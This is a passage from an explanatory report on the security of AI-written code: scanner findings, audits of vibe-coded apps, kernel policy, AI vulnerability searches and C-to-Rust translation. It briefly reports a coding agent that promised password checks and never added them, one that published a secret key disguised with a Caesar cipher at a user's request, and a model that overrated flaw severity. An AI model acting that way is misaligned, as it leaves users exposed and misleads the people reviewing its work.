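Agents also submit pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests by five agents in 2,807 fairly popular projects. They used keywords and a language model to find 675 that concerned security, then scanned each project before and after the proposed change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one new warning.

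These changes were meant to address security, and maintainers accepted about half of those with warnings. The last column below is calculated from each agent's results.

| Outcome | Pull requests | Added a new warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the project | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Warnings were as common in accepted changes as in rejected ones. Reviewers may have missed the flaws or dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Both probably happened, but the study did not check which warnings were real.

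Inefficient text-matching patterns produced 36% of the 853 warnings. Such patterns can take extremely long to process certain inputs, which lets an attacker slow down or stop a service. Command injection came next with 13%, followed by path traversal with 10%. However, 15 rejected Copilot pull requests contained 289 of the 306 pattern warnings and 92 of the 110 command injection warnings, so those two totals reflect a few very bad submissions more than agents' usual work. Rabbi and colleagues scanned only the security-related changes, so the 15.4% can't be applied to the other 32,921 pull requests.

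### Web applications that AI wrote almost entirely

The strongest evidence of real, exploitable flaws comes from an audit of finished applications, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). Deng, Fan and Meng collected 9,041 open-source applications in which at least 90% of the code was written by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description. They chose 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were online.

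Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. The researchers used AI to merge the reports and test whether an outsider could reach each flaw. Two of the researchers then examined the remaining 1,287 candidates and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. Two other specialists separately audited 20 applications and found nothing the main audit had missed.

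The audit found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), and about two-thirds of the flaws were rated "critical" or "high". Faulty access control was the largest group, with 339 flaws (29%). Injection came second with 199 (17%), but it affected more than half of the applications. One healthcare site exposed customer records through faulty access control. The audit also found a command injection flaw that gave an attacker full control of a server.

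Deng and colleagues attribute 160 of the flaws to "memory defects," by which they mean that the agent forgot a security requirement, not that a program misused memory. In one application, the agent left a note to add password verification later and never did, so anyone could log in with just an email address. In another, the agent added a check to new web addresses but left 11 older ones unprotected. Users also contributed, as when one instructed the agent to publish a secret key after disguising it with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and the agent did so.

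These results are much more convincing than raw scanner warnings, but they come from an unusual kind of software. Half of the 9,041 applications were built in about eight days or less, often by people who may have had little programming experience. A company's established product normally has more reviewers and older, better-tested parts. The audit also lacks a comparison group of human-written applications of similar size and purpose, and four AI auditors might find flaws in most of those too.

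Nearly all the applications used JavaScript or TypeScript, so the audit could hardly have found buffer overflows in their own code. It does show that much of the danger lies outside both memory errors and injection, as with the login page that accepted any password, a flaw no compiler would have detected.

### The Linux kernel's rules for AI-written code

Large C projects have responded mainly by holding a person responsible for the code. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a Linux kernel developer, revealed that a language model had written one of his accepted patches. Corbet (2025) reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that this surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Some developers feared a flood of patches that their senders couldn't explain. Others thought a ban would be impossible to enforce. QEMU, a program written in C that runs virtual machines,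 had already essentially banned AI-written contributions.

The Linux kernel developers decided to require disclosure of AI assistance rather than ban it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed on the main principles at a meeting in late 2025 and that the written policy arrived with Linux 7.0. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. A human must review all the AI-written code, take full responsibility for it and add that line.

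The Linux kernel's companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts the tools wrote and how they tested the result. Maintainers may ask for extra tests or reject the contribution. The rules don't apply to small conveniences such as completing a variable name. They also don't set a higher technical standard for AI-written C, so they rely on the person who signs off on the code to understand it.

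Kernel developers have disagreed about how to label AI help. The policy first asked for an "Assisted-by" line with the model's name and version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing these details with "LLM", arguing that the names gave companies free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated the proposal and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the lines altogether. One developer's copy of the kernel documentation contains the shorter label, but the version on the kernel's official website has no section on labels. The general request to disclose tool use remains.

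The labels are useful for research as well as review. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, pointed out in 2025 that they would help if someone ever needed to find every patch from a particular tool. Without the labels, a search like the radar's would count an AI-written kernel flaw as having no detectable AI involvement.

### No documented AI-written memory flaw in the kernel

Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of an AI assistant introducing a buffer overflow or use-after-free into the Linux kernel. The wolfCrypt flaw is the closest recorded case in a widely used C library, and exploiting it requires physical tampering. A case may exist in another large C or C++ project, since no one has searched them all systematically.

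The lack of a known case is weak evidence that AI-written C is safe. AI agents have contributed to such projects for only a short time, while memory errors can stay hidden for years. Developers may also have caught some in review. To test this more directly, researchers could build the projects that the LLMVul functions come from, run sanitizers and fuzzing on the 972 functions with buffer warnings, and check whether outside input can trigger any error they find. Farhad and Dass plan to build the software needed to compile and analyse complete projects, which would be a first step.

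## Whether instructions, checking tools and AI bug-finding remove the flaws

A team can act against these flaws when requesting code, checking the result and searching its existing code. In short tests, security instructions prevent many injection flaws, though the stricter code sometimes stops working. The evidence that they prevent memory errors is weaker. Checking tools track untrusted text well but object lifetimes poorly. AI models now find thousands of old memory errors in C and C++ code, much faster than maintainers fix them.

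### Written security requirements

Most tests of AI-written code leave security out of the prompt, so a model may fail because it can't write the safe version or because nobody asked for it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tried to separate these causes. Its author, Pedro Farinha, had built a manual of security requirements and a tool that selects the ones relevant to a task. The model received the selected requirements before it wrote any code. They stated what the code had to do, such as check all outside input, and included no sample code.

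The experiment used the 28 web services from BaxBench and 59 short Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges the test results.

| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
| DualGauge: also passed all functional tests | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench: worked | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
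| BaxBench: worked and resisted every attack | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

On BaxBench, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but mainly because fewer programs worked. Six services failed functional tests that their counterparts had passed. Four of them failed because their code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one service required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a five-character password. A real team would probably keep that rule and change the test. The other two failures were ordinary programming errors.

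The samples are very small. The security tests finished on both versions of a service in 17 cases. In four of these, only the version without the requirements was insecure, and the reverse never happened. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. When a coding agent wrote the services, the number that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 16 to 15 in one framework and from 18 to 16 in the other.

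The DualGauge result is statistically much stronger, because 23 tasks went from failing to passing the security tests and only three went the other way. The code passed all nine log injection tests with the requirements and none without them. The models Veracode tests get no security instructions and pass only about one log injection task in eight, so at least part of that failure may come from the prompt. However, the judge passed code that had never run in two tasks, and Farinha both wrote and evaluated the manual.

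Requirements also help only with the flaws they cover. For one service, the tool supplied 41 requirements, but none covered text-matching patterns that take too long on certain inputs, and the service failed the test for this flaw with or without them. A prompt based on the benchmark's own list of tested weaknesses did prevent the flaw, but developers don't normally have such a list.

Every program in this experiment was in Python, so the results don't cover memory errors. The evidence for C and C++ is mixed. A general security reminder clearly helped agents in the ETH Zurich study, but the warning about integer overflow in *Broken by Default* had little effect on memory allocation code.

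### Prompts, fine-tuning and conflicting results

A company can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case of secure code. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. They gave five models ten unfinished programs in each of four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) and scanned 9,600 answers, mostly with CodeQL. The averages below come from their results by language.

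| Method | Fall in total severity of warnings | Fall in answers with any warning |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model insecure code to avoid | 20% | 12% |
| A fixed list of security rules | 44% | 36% |
| Security instructions that the model wrote itself | 60% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning (four models) | 80% | 65% |

The figures for fine-tuning are probably too favourable. Each set of 54 training examples contained secure solutions to the same ten unfinished programs that the test used. The models may have learned those answers without becoming better at other tasks. Training the models on some types of program and testing them on others would be fairer.

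Showing models insecure code was the least effective approach, and in JavaScript it slightly increased the number of answers with warnings. The models were told not to write such code, but they may still have copied parts of the code they saw, as agents do with insecure code in a repository.

Fine-tuning removed every warning about SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation in all four models, and the two better prompts did almost as well. Warnings about command injection fell by 82% and 89% in two fine-tuned models. Poor input checks and missing limits on the number of requests were much more persistent. No single function call fixes them, because the right check depends on what the program expects.

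Some repairs created new flaws. Models that tried to check input more carefully often wrote slow text-matching patterns, a mistake also common in agents' security-related pull requests. In some cases, the code also passed fewer functional tests, which another language model had written. GPT-5's pass rate in Python, for example, fell from 96% to 83% when it was given the list of security rules.

Other studies give very different figures for prompts. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, cites reductions of between 56% and 94.5%, whereas the average fall in *Broken by Default* was four percentage points. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers measured the effect:

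- **The unit.** For GPT-4.1's Java code, the instructions that the model wrote itself cut total severity by 66% but cut the number of answers with a warning by only 32%.
- **The flaws.** A test full of SQL injection tasks will make almost any prompt look good, while one about integer overflow will not.
- **The language.** Those same instructions reduced severity by 79% in Python and 49% in Java.
- **The detail of the prompt.** In BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, naming the tested weaknesses raised the share of working, secure services from 56% to 69%.
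- **The treatment of broken code.** A study that only scans code for flaws will count a program that refuses all input as an improvement.

A prompt that cut SQL injection by 90% in one study may therefore do very little for a C project.

### What checking tools can follow

Static analysers catch injection flaws best when they trace data. The tool marks where outside text enters the program, such as a web form, and where text becomes a command, such as a database query call. It then follows the outside text through assignments and function calls, and warns if any reaches a command without passing through a step it recognises as safe. In the shop example, it would flag the query that joins strings and accept the one with a parameter. It doesn't need to predict what a visitor might type, because letting any outside text become part of the query is a flaw.

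The trace can break if the program saves the text in a database and reads it back later, or passes it through a library that the tool doesn't recognize. The tool may also raise a false alarm when a project escapes the text with its own function. Developers can reduce both problems by describing their libraries and functions to the tool.

Whether a line of code causes an arithmetic error can depend on the values it receives. The line `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` is safe if earlier code limits *n* to 1,000, and unsafe if a 32-bit program accepts any *n* from a file. The line is the same in both cases, so a tool that only matches patterns has to flag both or neither. More advanced analysers estimate the range of *n*, but they often lose track of that range when *n* passes through several functions.

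Lifetime errors are even harder, because a call to `free` looks the same whether or not another part of the program still has the address. Threatcop, a security company, describes a Windows flaw, CVE-2026-33824, in which a network service freed the same memory twice. The flaw spanned six source files and couldn't be identified from any one of them. An attacker could trigger it over the network without logging in.

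Sanitizers catch many errors of this kind, but only on the paths that a test runs. Only a malformed message could trigger the OpenSSL lifetime error of June 2026, so tests with valid messages would never have caught it. Fuzzing reaches more paths, but some require a combination of conditions that random changes to the input rarely produce.

Even on injection-prone code, two analysers can produce different findings. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues scanned their samples with a second tool, Semgrep, its findings overlapped with CodeQL's by 67% on average. In VULBENCH-CPP, whether AI or people appeared to write worse C++ depended on the tool used.

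A team can send a tool's warnings back to the model and ask it to fix the code. Surikov tested this with four Claude models and 26 Python tasks, running each set-up ten times per model. In one set-up, a second model reviewed the code and the first model tried to fix the problems it reported. Scanner warnings fell by 42%, from an average of 1.34 per program to 0.78. The drop was 57% when the first model also received warnings from the scanners CodeQL and Bandit.

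The second result may overstate how many flaws were fixed, because the scanners that supplied the warnings also scored the repairs, and a model could remove a warning without removing the flaw. Between 15% and 22% of repairs also introduced at least one new type of warning, so a team needs to scan the code again after each repair.

### AI searches of old C and C++ code

AI models can read several files together and consider how they interact, so they are better suited than pattern matchers to finding lifetime errors. The largest published search is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software.

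Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated "high" or "critical". Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and the later ones come from Anthropic (2026).

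| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Projects | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in total, most of which nobody had reviewed.

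Most of the published flaws are memory errors. Of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic lists, 50 concern reads or writes outside a buffer, 15 concern use-after-free and only six concern injection, though a few flaws have two records. The memory errors include the FreeBSD overflow and the OpenSSL lifetime error described earlier. They are so common partly because many of the chosen projects are in C or C++. Still, the records show that AI searches can find the errors that pattern matching handles worst, including some in code that specialists had tested for years.

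### False reports and the wait for patches

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and judged 94.2% of them valid. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "valid" includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. The rate doesn't cover the 3,225 reports, almost two-thirds of the total, that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review.

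In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public record of individual findings. The record listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the reported accuracy. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known flaw or when an edit creates a new entry, so not all 245 were false alarms.

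Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws "high" or "critical", while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Counts of serious flaws that rely on the model's own ratings are therefore likely to be much too high.

A valid finding is not always a vulnerability. Garrity reports that Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and curl is unusually well tested, so it probably had fewer flaws left to find than most C projects.

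Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the project's payments for bug reports in early 2026 after it received many reports of made-up bugs. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he described a different problem. Most reports were technically sound by then, but there were many more of them, several people often sent the same one, and many concerned bugs that didn't affect security. Each report took hours or days to assess, though the fix was usually quick.

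Anthropic's average time to patch a serious flaw, two weeks, is too optimistic. Anthropic published the average in May, only weeks after the project began, and it presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it could not include a flaw that takes six months to fix. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose period for private repair has ended.

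The cost of review limits companies too. Stenberg quoted an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells security software, for an application with 1.8 million lines of code. The AI search cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, not including the cost of any fixes.

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, uses several models and tries to confirm each flaw as part of the search. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that it found 16 new Windows flaws, ten of them in the kernel. Microsoft also ran the system on old versions of two Windows components. The system found 96% of the known flaws in one and all of them in the other, according to InfoQ (2026). These rates show that it can find flaws like those people had already found, but they don't measure false alarms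 or flaws that everyone has missed.

In a pilot with six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This spares maintainers most of the assessment, but GitHub and Microsoft have to do it instead, and few projects have such help.

Faster patching risks breaking systems. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the 2025 total. They also describe outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and others, which suggested that hurried patches were the cause.

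### AI tools in published security fixes

AI tools also write some of the repairs. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the commits cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories for traces of AI tools. They found traces in 469 advisories, after excluding 29 in which the "Devin" named in the commit messages was a person, not the coding agent. In 448 of the 469, a commit credited an AI tool directly, usually Claude. In the other 21, the commit only added instructions or settings for an AI tool.

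The share grew from 1% of the advisories published in 2025 to between 6% and 10% each month from July to September 2026. As with the Georgia Tech list, the real share is probably higher because some signatures are missing.

Advisories with AI traces concerned code injection more often than other advisories from the same months (5.3% against 3.5%), as well as access to files outside the permitted folder (10.7% against 7.4%). They concerned cross-site scripting half as often. These differences may come from the kinds of project that use agents. GitHub's reviewed advisories cover packages in ecosystems such as Python's and JavaScript's, so the study provides little evidence about repairs to C programs.

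GitHub took an average of 22 days to review published advisories with AI traces and 19 days to review the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures do not measure how long developers took to write the fixes. Segal and colleagues did not test whether the fixes worked or introduced new flaws, and some of the cited commits may be tests or related changes. The study therefore shows that AI tools take part in repairs, but not how many flaws they remove.

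### Livshits's argument against AI checkers

Livshits argues that better searching for flaws can't solve the problem, because it uses one unreliable system to check another. In his description, a model writes code, a second tool checks it and perhaps a third attacks it. Each can miss flaws, so a program that passes every check may still be insecure.

His first reason is that a large program can run in far more ways than anyone can test. The most valuable flaws tend to lie behind rare combinations of conditions, such as an error during an unusual operation under heavy load, so a search that finds no flaws has often just failed to reach them.

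Testing that finds no flaws can be weak evidence that a program is safe. Suppose a flaw appears in one random run out of a million. A defender who makes 100,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, while an attacker who makes ten million will almost certainly find it. Livshits adds that defenders have to cover the whole program and avoid disrupting live systems, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes.

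He also argues that AI-written code may have little "forward security", meaning that code able to withstand today's models may fail against next year's. Attackers may also have private models or better hardware than defenders. A clean result therefore becomes weaker evidence of security over time, even if the code doesn't change.

Formal proof could give a lasting guarantee, but Livshits doubts that it suits the way people use AI tools. Someone has to state what the program should do and resolve the cases that the prover can't decide. He cites a system that verified 83% of correct programs in a test, which would leave a person to judge the rest. Developers who accept AI changes by default are unlikely to do this work carefully.

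Livshits would instead enforce security rules while the model writes, and the rules would have to be absolute. He mentions an earlier method that raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92% by steering a model towards secure code, but steering only makes secure code more likely, and the other 8% of programs were still insecure. Under absolute rules, the system could not output an array access without a bounds check, or put a visitor's text into a web page without escaping it.

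Such rules are difficult to apply to most language models, which write a program from beginning to end. If a half-written program has read a visitor's comment but not yet escaped it, a checker can't tell whether later lines will escape it. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which produce a rough version of the whole text and refine it in steps. A checker could examine the complete program during this process and insert what is missing. He expects this to be practical because most security fixes change only one or two lines, usually within a single function.

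The paper contains no experiment, so the proposal is untested. A short fix can also require understanding a lot of code. One added line might have repaired the Windows flaw that spanned six files, but a system would have had to understand all six to know where to put it. In C, adding a required bounds check also means finding or supplying the array's length, which the language doesn't store.

### Whether defenders can search first

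Defenders may, however, use the same models as attackers, and use them earlier. Project Glasswing is based on this idea, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* supports it as a way to help overworked maintainers. Defenders also have the source code, the tests and the authority to change the program. They can repeat the search whenever a better model appears, which would partly answer the point about forward security. AI models can also read the code and look for the rare path directly, unlike the random runs in the example above.

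The Firefox result supports both sides. Mythos Preview found many flaws that remained after a search with Opus 4.6, as Livshits would predict, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. But Mozilla found and fixed these flaws itself, with a model that the public could not yet use.

Early access helps only if fixes reach users before attackers have similar models. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source fixes provide such clues because projects usually publish the corrected code before most users have installed it. The 4,500 reported flaws without a known patch suggest that many projects are already running out of time to benefit from early access.

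Published counts of discovered flaws can't show whether the total is falling, because they leave out the flaws added in the meantime. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same projects for several years and record when each flaw was added, whether an AI tool wrote the code, when the flaw was fixed and when most users had installed the fix.

Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing separate searches. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second search found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, the total is about 200, and the two searches together missed about 60. If 70 had appeared in both, the total would be about 114, with about four missed. This method assumes the searches are independent. Models with similar training probably find the same easy flaws, which would make the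 estimate of remaining flaws too low.

The most direct test of Livshits's argument would be to save a copy of a program after developers have fixed every flaw one model found, then search that copy with each new model. If every new model finds dozens of serious flaws, a clean result from one model offers little lasting protection. If the numbers shrink towards zero, and also stay low in newly added code, defenders may be able to find nearly all the flaws.

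## Whether safer languages and interfaces remove the flaws

Android offers the best long-term evidence on whether changing languages reduces memory errors. These errors made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025, although most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. AI has made it much easier to translate old code into Rust, but the translations don't always behave like the originals. Changing languages doesn't remove injection flaws, because preventing them depends on how libraries accept commands.

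### Why old code becomes safer

Google (2024) reported that its free fuzzing service had helped find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects, but by then the company was concentrating on preventing new ones.

The reasoning depends on how long flaws last. People keep finding and fixing flaws in code that is in use. If they have the same chance of finding each remaining flaw every year, the number of old flaws falls exponentially, and the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−t/L), where *L* is the average number of years a flaw lasts.

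Google used an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years in a simulation based on Android and similar projects. At that rate, about 13.5% of the flaws (e^(−2)) remain after five years, which is the 7.4-fold drop mentioned earlier. Google's lower estimate, a 3.4-fold drop, implies an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

Suppose a team's C++ code gains 100 memory flaws a year. The number of flaws levels off at 100 × *L*, when people fix as many each year as the team adds. If the team then writes all new code in a language that adds none, the total falls quickly:

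| Years after the change | Flaws left if the average lifetime is 2.5 years | Flaws left if it is 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 410 |
| 1 | 168 | 321 |
| 3 | 75 | 197 |
| 5 | 34 | 121 |

The team hasn't rewritten any old code. Google simulated a more gradual change of language, spread over ten years in a codebase that doubled every six years. In the simulation, memory flaws fell even though the amount of memory-unsafe code grew.

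AI searches found thousands of old flaws in 2026, which suggests that old code was less safe than the formula implies. These searches could also shorten the average lifetime of flaws, but only if maintainers fix each one before attackers find it.

### Android's results since 2019

The figure for 2025 comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which compares it with an industry norm of 70%. That norm is rough. Google cites Microsoft's figure of 70% of vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, and 68% of the exploited zero-days tracked by its own Project Zero team. Android's own record is a better comparison because it follows one product over time.

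The number of memory flaws in Android also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their falling share wasn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common. Google projected 36 memory flaws for the whole of 2024. It was also making its old C++ code safer during these years, so the change of language may not explain the whole decline. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, contributed alongside Rust.

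Android's developers also rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Projects were not assigned to languages at random, so the easier ones may have gone to Rust. If Rust itself explains the difference, that matters for AI-written code, because reviewers are already struggling with the volume. Vander Stoep does not give the share of Android's code that AI tools wrote.

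### One near miss in five million lines

In 2025 Google found a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes images. Google fixed the flaw before any public release but still assigned it an identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get priority.

Attackers could not have exploited the flaw in the Rust code on devices that used Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo uses an older kind of defence, placing guard pages, which a program may not touch, around large blocks of memory. A write past the end of a block would hit a guard page and crash the program before it could change other data. Not every Android manufacturer has to use Scudo, however, and a gap in Google's crash reports slowed the diagnosis.

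Android had about five million lines of Rust, so one flaw gives a density of 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, or 5,000 times as high. Vander Stoep reports the difference more cautiously as "more than 1000x".

An estimate from a single case is very uncertain, but chance can't explain a gap this large. With one observed flaw, the 95% confidence interval for the true average extends up to about 5.6 flaws in the same code, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still roughly 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

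The difference in age is a more serious problem, since people have had longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. If all the Rust were two years old and flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, people would have found about 55% of them. Correcting for this would roughly double the Rust figure. The correction could be much larger if researchers have searched the Rust code less thoroughly, perhaps because they expect to find little. Vander Stoep also doesn't explain how Google calculated the figure of 1,000, or whether the Rust and C++ code did equally risky jobs. The exact ratio therefore means little, though Rust would still be far ahead if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

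About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they would contain about 200 memory flaws, but Google had found one. Even with 200, Android's Rust would average 40 flaws per million lines, a twenty-fifth of the density in C and C++.

### AI translation of existing programs

Google's approach leaves old code in place because rewriting it used to cost too much. *TRACTOR*, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to automate the translation of C into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool for the programme. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system for translating interpreters.

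Two companies have translated software they use themselves into Rust. Google converted giflib, a C library that reads GIF images (何, 2026, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*). Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, was written in Zig, a newer language that, like C, makes the programmer responsible for releasing memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how AI agents translated it.

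| Original program | Lines | Test results | `unsafe` code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 small C projects (IDEAS) | 150–3,000 each | 75 passed all their tests with the better model | Only in wrappers for C callers |
| libgit2 command-line example, C (IDEAS) | about 112,000 | Some commands crashed at first | None |
| Six interpreters, C (Reboot) | 6,000–23,000 each | Passed all supplied tests and 62–92% of unseen ones | None |
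| giflib, C (Google) | about 3,000 | Same images from over 30 million files | Probably only where C programs call it |
| Bun, Zig | 535,496 | Passed the existing test suite | 13,365 blocks |

The libgit2 translation shows why a program that compiles may still not work. IDEAS makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` code in the translated modules, and the model tries again until its code compiles. The developers withheld libgit2's tests, so the compiler was the only check. The result had no `unsafe` blocks, but `git blame`, which uses the library to show who last changed each line, crashed immediately. The model had compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. It had also left several file functions as empty placeholders, which still compiled.

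The translation cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 functions and data structures, or roughly $2,500. Repairs took another $6.50 and eight hours of a developer's time. After that, a benchmark script ran without crashing and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on a large project. Arvinte and Cornelius don't report checking the output of all the other commands this way, so more differences may remain.

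Tests help, but a model can pass the ones it is given without reproducing the whole program. Reboot first strips an interpreter down to a minimal version, such as one that can only print text. It translates that version and then restores one feature at a time, testing the complete program at every step. All six translations passed every test that Reboot had used, but they failed between 8% and 38% of the tests it had not used, which is too many for a company to replace a working interpreter with one of them.

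Wang and colleagues also put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter in C, and translated it. Translation removed the memory errors among them, including buffer overflows and uses after free. Each of the six translations cost between $460 and $1,780, took 28 to 90 hours, and needed at most 11 short interventions by a person. Most of the translated interpreters ran 1.28 to 1.51 times slower than the originals, which some users would not accept.

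The tests for the 80 small projects were weaker in one respect, because some projects had only one test. They also covered only behaviour that C defines, because a translation should not reproduce what a C program does after, for example, writing outside an array. AI can write missing tests. Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 of the projects, which on average exercised 88% of the branches in the code and cost $13 per project. IDEAS did as well with these tests as with tests that experts had written.

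Google's comparison was the most thorough. Its engineers ran the original C version of giflib and the new Rust version on real GIF files, then on 200 million artificial inputs over six days. People still had to correct the AI's handling of pointers, especially where C programs call the library. The comparison also exposed an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced in the C version. By the time outside researchers reported it as CVE-2026-26740, Google's own systems were running the Rust version.

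Google then removed the sandbox that had isolated image decoding because it considered the Rust version safe enough. This reduced delays, and InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the library kept its speed. But it also removed a second layer of defence, which the CrabbyAVIF flaw shows can still be useful for Rust.

A translation also has to be readable for people to maintain it. *SACTOR* (2026) tested a different system on 50 samples and reported an average success rate of 85% for code that stayed close to the C original, but 52% for code in normal Rust style. This matters for Bradley and Sastry's proposal in *The Great Refactor* to use AI to rewrite important open-source libraries that lack resources. A volunteer who knows C may be unable or unwilling to maintain a Rust version.

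### The unsafe code left in Bun

Bun's translation was the largest and had the most `unsafe` code. Sumner chose a line-by-line port to keep the program's structure familiar and planned to tidy up the code later. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work in 11 days. Willison (2026) puts the cost at around $165,000 at public prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

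At least two other agents checked each agent's code for mistakes. In one case, they found that the new code used a C library to close a connection later, but Rust freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used that memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated before the release of the port from Zig to Rust, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. It estimated that developers could convert about 9,300 of them to safe code, while about 4,000 would have to stay, often because they connect to C and C++ libraries. Some functions marked as safe could also cause memory errors, and the audit recommended fixing those first. The audit doesn't include a comparable count of dangerous places in the Zig version, so it can't show how much safer the port is.

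### How well AI writes Rust

Much less evidence exists on new Rust code that AI writes from scratch. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, nikomatsakis (2026), one of Rust's designers, argues that the language is a very good fit for coding agents, but he offers an opinion without measurements. The libgit2 translation gives his view some support. The model's code never failed to compile more than four times in a row, apparently because clear compiler errors help AI models as they help people.

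No published study appears to compare memory errors in Rust and C++ code that the same models wrote for the same tasks. Researchers could repeat the contest experiment by Mahmud and colleagues in Rust. In safe Rust, the buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs in those AI-written programs would mostly become compiler errors or controlled crashes. Integer overflows, the most common error, could still give wrong answers.

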